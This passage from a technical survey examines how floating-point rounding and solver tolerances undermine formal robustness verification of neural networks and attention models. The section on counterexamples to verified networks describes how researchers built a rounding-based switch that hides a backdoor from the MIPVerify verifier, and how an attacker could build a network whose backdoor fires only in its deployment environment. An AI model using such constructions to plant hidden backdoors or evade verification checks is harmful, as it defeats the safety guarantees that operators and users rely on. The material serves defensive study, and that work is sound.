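The feasibility tolerance matters more when an encoding has to express a strict inequality. In the sorting encoding of sparsemax, the binary variable $\zeta_k$ records whether $\rho_k$ is positive. Liao and colleagues separate the two cases with a constant $\eta=10^{-6}$:

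$$\rho_k\le\zeta_k,\qquad -\rho_k+\eta\le M_k^-(1-\zeta_k).$$

In exact arithmetic, $\zeta_k=0$ requires $\rho_k\le 0$ and $\zeta_k=1$ requires $\rho_k\ge 10^{-6}$, so neither value is allowed when $0<\rho_k<10^{-6}$. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, the solver can accept $\zeta_k=0$ up to $\rho_k=10^{-6}$ and $\zeta_k=1$ from $\rho_k=0$, so it can accept either value in that range. It might also reject both, for instance if preprocessing applies the constraints more strictly.

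Accepting the wrong value causes only a small error by itself. With scores of 0.5 and −0.499999, $\rho_2$ is $10^{-6}$ and the correct weights are 0.9999995 and 0.0000005. If the solver leaves the second token out of the support, the outputs become 1 and 0.000001. The error is small because sparsemax is continuous, but later layers can magnify it.

Rejecting both values is riskier because it removes inputs from the search. Like the strict inequality in the sorting step, this could produce a false proof. That would require a rare coincidence, such as two unperturbed tokens whose scores are always the two highest in their row and always differ by between 0.999999 and 1. The encoding without sorting avoids the problem.

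### How a large constant leaks

The integrality tolerance lets the solver treat $\zeta_k=0.99999$ as 1. The second constraint then still has $10^{-5}M_k^-$ on its right-hand side, so it permits a negative $\rho_k$ for a token that should be outside the support.

| $M_k^-$ | Approximate lowest $\rho_k$ allowed with $\zeta_k=0.99999$ |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.00008 |
| 1,000 | −0.01 |
| 100,000 | −1 |

The first row uses the largest constant needed for ten scores between −0.5 and 0.5. The last row's constant could occur if a developer chose one very large value instead of computing bounds. For scores of 0.5 and −1.4, $\rho_2$ is −0.9 and the correct weights are 1 and 0. The leak lets the solver put both tokens in the support, which lowers the threshold from −0.5 to about −0.95 and gives the first token a weight of 1.45. Adding the bound $p_i\le 1$, or requiring the weights to sum to one, would exclude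 this solution.

Leaks of this kind add false solutions, which can produce a false counterexample or make the minimum perturbation look smaller than it is. They do not by themselves produce a false proof, which comes from errors that remove real solutions, such as an interval that is slightly too narrow or a subproblem that the solver wrongly declares infeasible.

### Counterexamples to verified networks

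Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for failures in networks trained to resist attacks. They started with 32 handwritten digits and 32 CIFAR-10 photographs that MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, had certified as robust. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, which brought the smallest margin in the neighborhood close to zero. Starting from the input with that margin, they made random changes of up to $2\times10^{-7}$ per pixel until rounding changed the class.

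They repeated this for five ways of computing convolutions in the PyTorch library. They found counterexamples in 82 of 320 cases, of which 66 were photographs. The fastest of the five methods, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32.

The attack works on darkened images chosen for their tiny margins, so the 82 cases do not show how often verification fails on ordinary images. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports counterexamples within the certified radius of unaltered test images.

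Loose bounds gave some protection. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, whereas MIPVerify declared every digit in both sets robust. When Jia and Rinard could also design the network, they fooled CROWN too.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed networks in which rounding error is large. The key unit adds a very large number, its negative and 1. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. A solver that adds the terms in another order can get 0 and treat the unit as always off. The researchers ran MIPVerify on 8,500 versions with Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, and it missed the counterexamples every time.

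Zombori and colleagues then used this unit as a switch for a backdoor in the digit classifier for which Tjeng and colleagues had computed a worst-case error rate of 4.38%. Whenever the top left pixel exceeds 0.05, the network adds one to the digit it would otherwise have predicted. Since each pixel can change by 0.1, the true worst-case error rate is 100%, but MIPVerify still returned 4.38%. The huge weights would look suspicious, but the attack also worked on most small test networks with those weights spread over 20 or 50 layers.

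Better arithmetic in the verifier would expose this backdoor, but an attacker can reverse the construction. Suppose a unit computes $1-((10^{17}+1)-10^{17})$. Its exact value is 0, so a verifier with perfect arithmetic correctly treats it as always off. In double precision, the deployed unit outputs 1 and can activate a backdoor. An attacker who knows the deployment environment could design a network whose backdoor activates only there.

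### False proofs from current tools

In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, presented at a workshop in July 2026, Tsao and Talbot tested current verifiers on nine small ReLU problems from the 2025 verification competition. They switched off the attacks that many tools run before attempting a proof. On a CPU, α,β-CROWN then declared two networks safe although other tools found counterexamples. On a GPU, it repeated one of these errors, and PyRAT made two errors of the same kind.

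α,β-CROWN had solved the whole benchmark with no incorrect results in its competition configuration. Attacks can therefore hide errors in the proof procedure, because a verifier stops once an attack finds a counterexample and never attempts the false proof. Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding, but they do not separate rounding from other possible causes, such as software bugs.

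They also compared Gurobi 12.0.3 with a solver that returns intervals guaranteed to contain a solution. On a system of six trigonometric equations, three of Gurobi's six values fell outside their intervals, but only by about $10^{-14}$, which is far below the feasibility tolerance. This shows that Gurobi's solution is approximate, but it doesn't show that Gurobi would produce a false proof.

### Making the verifier's answer safe

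It takes one forward pass to run a proposed counterexample through the deployed model. This removes false counterexamples but cannot confirm a proof.

A developer might also verify a radius of 0.1 and claim robustness only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this buffer does not guarantee robustness, since the verifier's answer at 0.1 may be wrong. A guarantee requires a proof that the total rounding error is smaller than the buffer.

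Directed rounding provides such a proof for the verifier's own calculations. It rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so each interval still contains the exact value. Verifiers that use it may settle few problems. PyRAT supports this mode only on a CPU, where it settled one of the nine problems within five minutes. Tsao and Talbot's solver JET uses directed rounding on graphics processors. It made no errors, but it proved no network safe and settled only two problems, both by finding counterexamples.

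Safe dual bounds let an ordinary solver do most of the work. Suppose a branch-and-bound subproblem is the linear program of minimizing $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax\ge b$ and $l\le x\le u$. For any nonnegative multipliers $y$,

$$c^\top x\ \ge\ b^\top y+\sum_j\min_{l_j\le x_j\le u_j}(c-A^\top y)_j\,x_j.$$

The solver supplies approximate multipliers $y$, and a short calculation with directed rounding evaluates the right-hand side. The bound remains valid despite errors in $y$, though they can weaken it.

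For example, the smallest $x$ between 0 and 1 with $3x\ge 1$ is $1/3$. If the solver returns $y=0.3334$ instead of $1/3$, $b^\top y$ alone is 0.3334, which is too high for a valid lower bound. The second term is the minimum of $(1-3\times0.3334)x$ over $0\le x\le 1$, which is −0.0002, and adding it gives a valid bound of 0.3332.

The calculation needs finite bounds on the variables but takes little more than one matrix multiplication per subproblem. For attention scores and value mixing, the verifier also has to round the McCormick inequalities outward.

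Exact rational arithmetic would avoid rounding in the solver. Jia and Rinard expect it to be too slow for neural networks and point out that the verifier would also have to compute every big-M constant exactly. The result would then hold only for a deployed network that also computes exactly, and the standard software libraries do not run networks that way.

With proof checking, the solver finds a proof and a much simpler program verifies it. The solver would save its search tree and the multipliers for each final subproblem. The checker could then confirm that the subproblems cover the whole neighborhood and that each bound rules out a counterexample. For exponentials, it would also need to check the tangents and secants that bound them.

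At the fastest setting for the lane departure transformer, one of these proofs would take about 10 gigabytes before compression. The search visited about 495,000 nodes per input, about half of which would be final subproblems, and the proof would store an eight-byte multiplier for each of roughly 5,100 constraints in each final subproblem. Commercial solvers' steps are also hard to record because the solvers rewrite the problem with proprietary techniques before and during the search.

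### Covering the deployed network's rounding

A verifier can include the deployed network's rounding errors by widening the output range of each operation. For a sum of $n$ products at relative precision $\delta$, a standard bound on the error is

$$\frac{n\delta}{1-n\delta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_ix_i|.$$

The bound holds for every order of addition, so the verifier does not need to model how the hardware splits the sum. For the 768 coordinates of a token in GPT-2 small, single precision gives a factor of about $4.6\times10^{-5}$. If the hardware accumulated the sum in bfloat16, $n\delta$ would be 3 and the formula would give no bound. The bound also does not cover faster convolution methods that calculate different intermediate products.

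For a unit that adds $10^{17}$, $-10^{17}$ and 1, the bound on the rounding error is about 67 in double precision. A verifier that allowed for this error could not classify the unit as always off, so it would not falsely certify the backdoored network.

Quantization can remove rounding errors instead of bounding them. Suppose all activations and weights are multiples of $1/16$. Every exact sum of their products is then a multiple of $1/256$, so if the computed sum is off by less than $1/512$, rounding it to the nearest such multiple recovers the exact value. Jia and Rinard suggest this approach for ordinary layers. The same idea works for query–key products, but softmax weights are generally not multiples of a fixed number. A quantized attention layer would have to round them, and the verifier would have to encode that rounding as part of the model.

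To defend against their own attack with less computation, Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged but prevents the large weights from canceling exactly. The backdoor stops working in about half of the cases. In a perturbed classifier where it still worked, MIPVerify found it for 98.3% of the test images. The defense targets one known attack and does not make other proofs sound.

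Attention verifiers have adopted few of these protections. Liao and colleagues report no tolerance settings and no check of the solver's counterexamples in the original network. *GenBaB* runs inside α,β-CROWN, one of the tools that gave wrong answers in the 2026 tests. The soundness theorems in *Vertex-Softmax* assume real arithmetic, but its main results use ordinary floating point, with separate interval checks of the softmax step. Ataei uses safe dual bounds with an explicit allowance for rounding, which protects the certificate from solver inaccuracy, a separate problem from rounding in GPT-2 itself.

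### Inputs between the verified points

Even without rounding errors, a local proof covers only the neighborhood of one input. This neighborhood is especially thin for the lane departure transformer, because the proof lets only 12 of the input's 140 numbers vary. A new driving situation that differs even slightly in any of the first nine time steps is outside the neighborhood.

Verifying a random sample can support a statistical claim about other inputs. If 100 independently chosen inputs are all robust, then with 95% confidence fewer than 3% of inputs from the same population are not. Each perceptron in the lane departure experiments passed on 20 inputs, for which the limit is about 14%. The claim fails if the deployed system encounters traffic from a different population than the sample.

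Exact verification is too slow to replace sampling with a check of each input as it arrives. It took 223 seconds on average, and the lane departure model predicts events within the next second. Liao and colleagues also compare the model's answers on perturbed inputs with the true label, which is not available on the road. Comparing them with the model's answer on the original input would remove the need for a label, but the proof would then not show that the answer is correct.

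### Disturbances outside the norm ball

A norm ball limits the size of a change but may not match the disturbances that occur in practice. A small rotation of an image can change some pixels completely and so fall outside a ball that allows changes of 0.1. Some verifiers instead define the neighborhood by the angle of rotation. For driving data, Liao and colleagues suggest deriving the radius from a physical quantity such as the car's lateral acceleration. A manufacturer could compare that radius with the sensor's documented error.

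The number of perturbed tokens also limits the claim. Separate proofs for each token do not prove robustness when several tokens change at once. Suppose the margin is $1-x_1-x_2$ and each $x_i$ can range from −0.6 to 0.6. Changing either one alone leaves a margin of at least 0.4, but changing both can lower it to −0.2. If sensor noise affects all ten time steps, a manufacturer needs a proof in which all ten vary together.

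### Embeddings and text

For language models, many verifiers perturb the vector that represents a word. An attacker who can only edit text cannot choose an arbitrary vector. If the ball around a word's vector contains no other word's vector, a proof for that ball covers only the original sentence. A counterexample inside the ball may not correspond to any sentence. Either result can still matter if an attacker or a hardware fault can alter the vectors directly.

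A list of allowed replacement words describes text changes better, and the exact algorithm for such lists works for a single attention head. But a proof for a fixed number of tokens doesn't cover inserted words, which add tokens, or misspellings that split one word into several tokens.

Ataei's perturbations of normalized vectors are further from the text and include vectors that layer normalization could never produce. The certificate is still valid, but the worst case may be unreachable. Ataei also holds the scale of the final layer normalization constant to convert a head's output into its direct contribution to the margin between two words. In the real model, that scale can change with the input.

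### Changes to the model

A proof covers only the network that was verified. If softmax or layer normalization was replaced before verification, the proof does not cover the original network. Retraining, pruning or converting the model to lower precision after verification also creates a different network, which needs a new proof. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* cites earlier work showing that verifiers designed for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for quantized ones, so a developer who quantizes the model may also need a different verifier.
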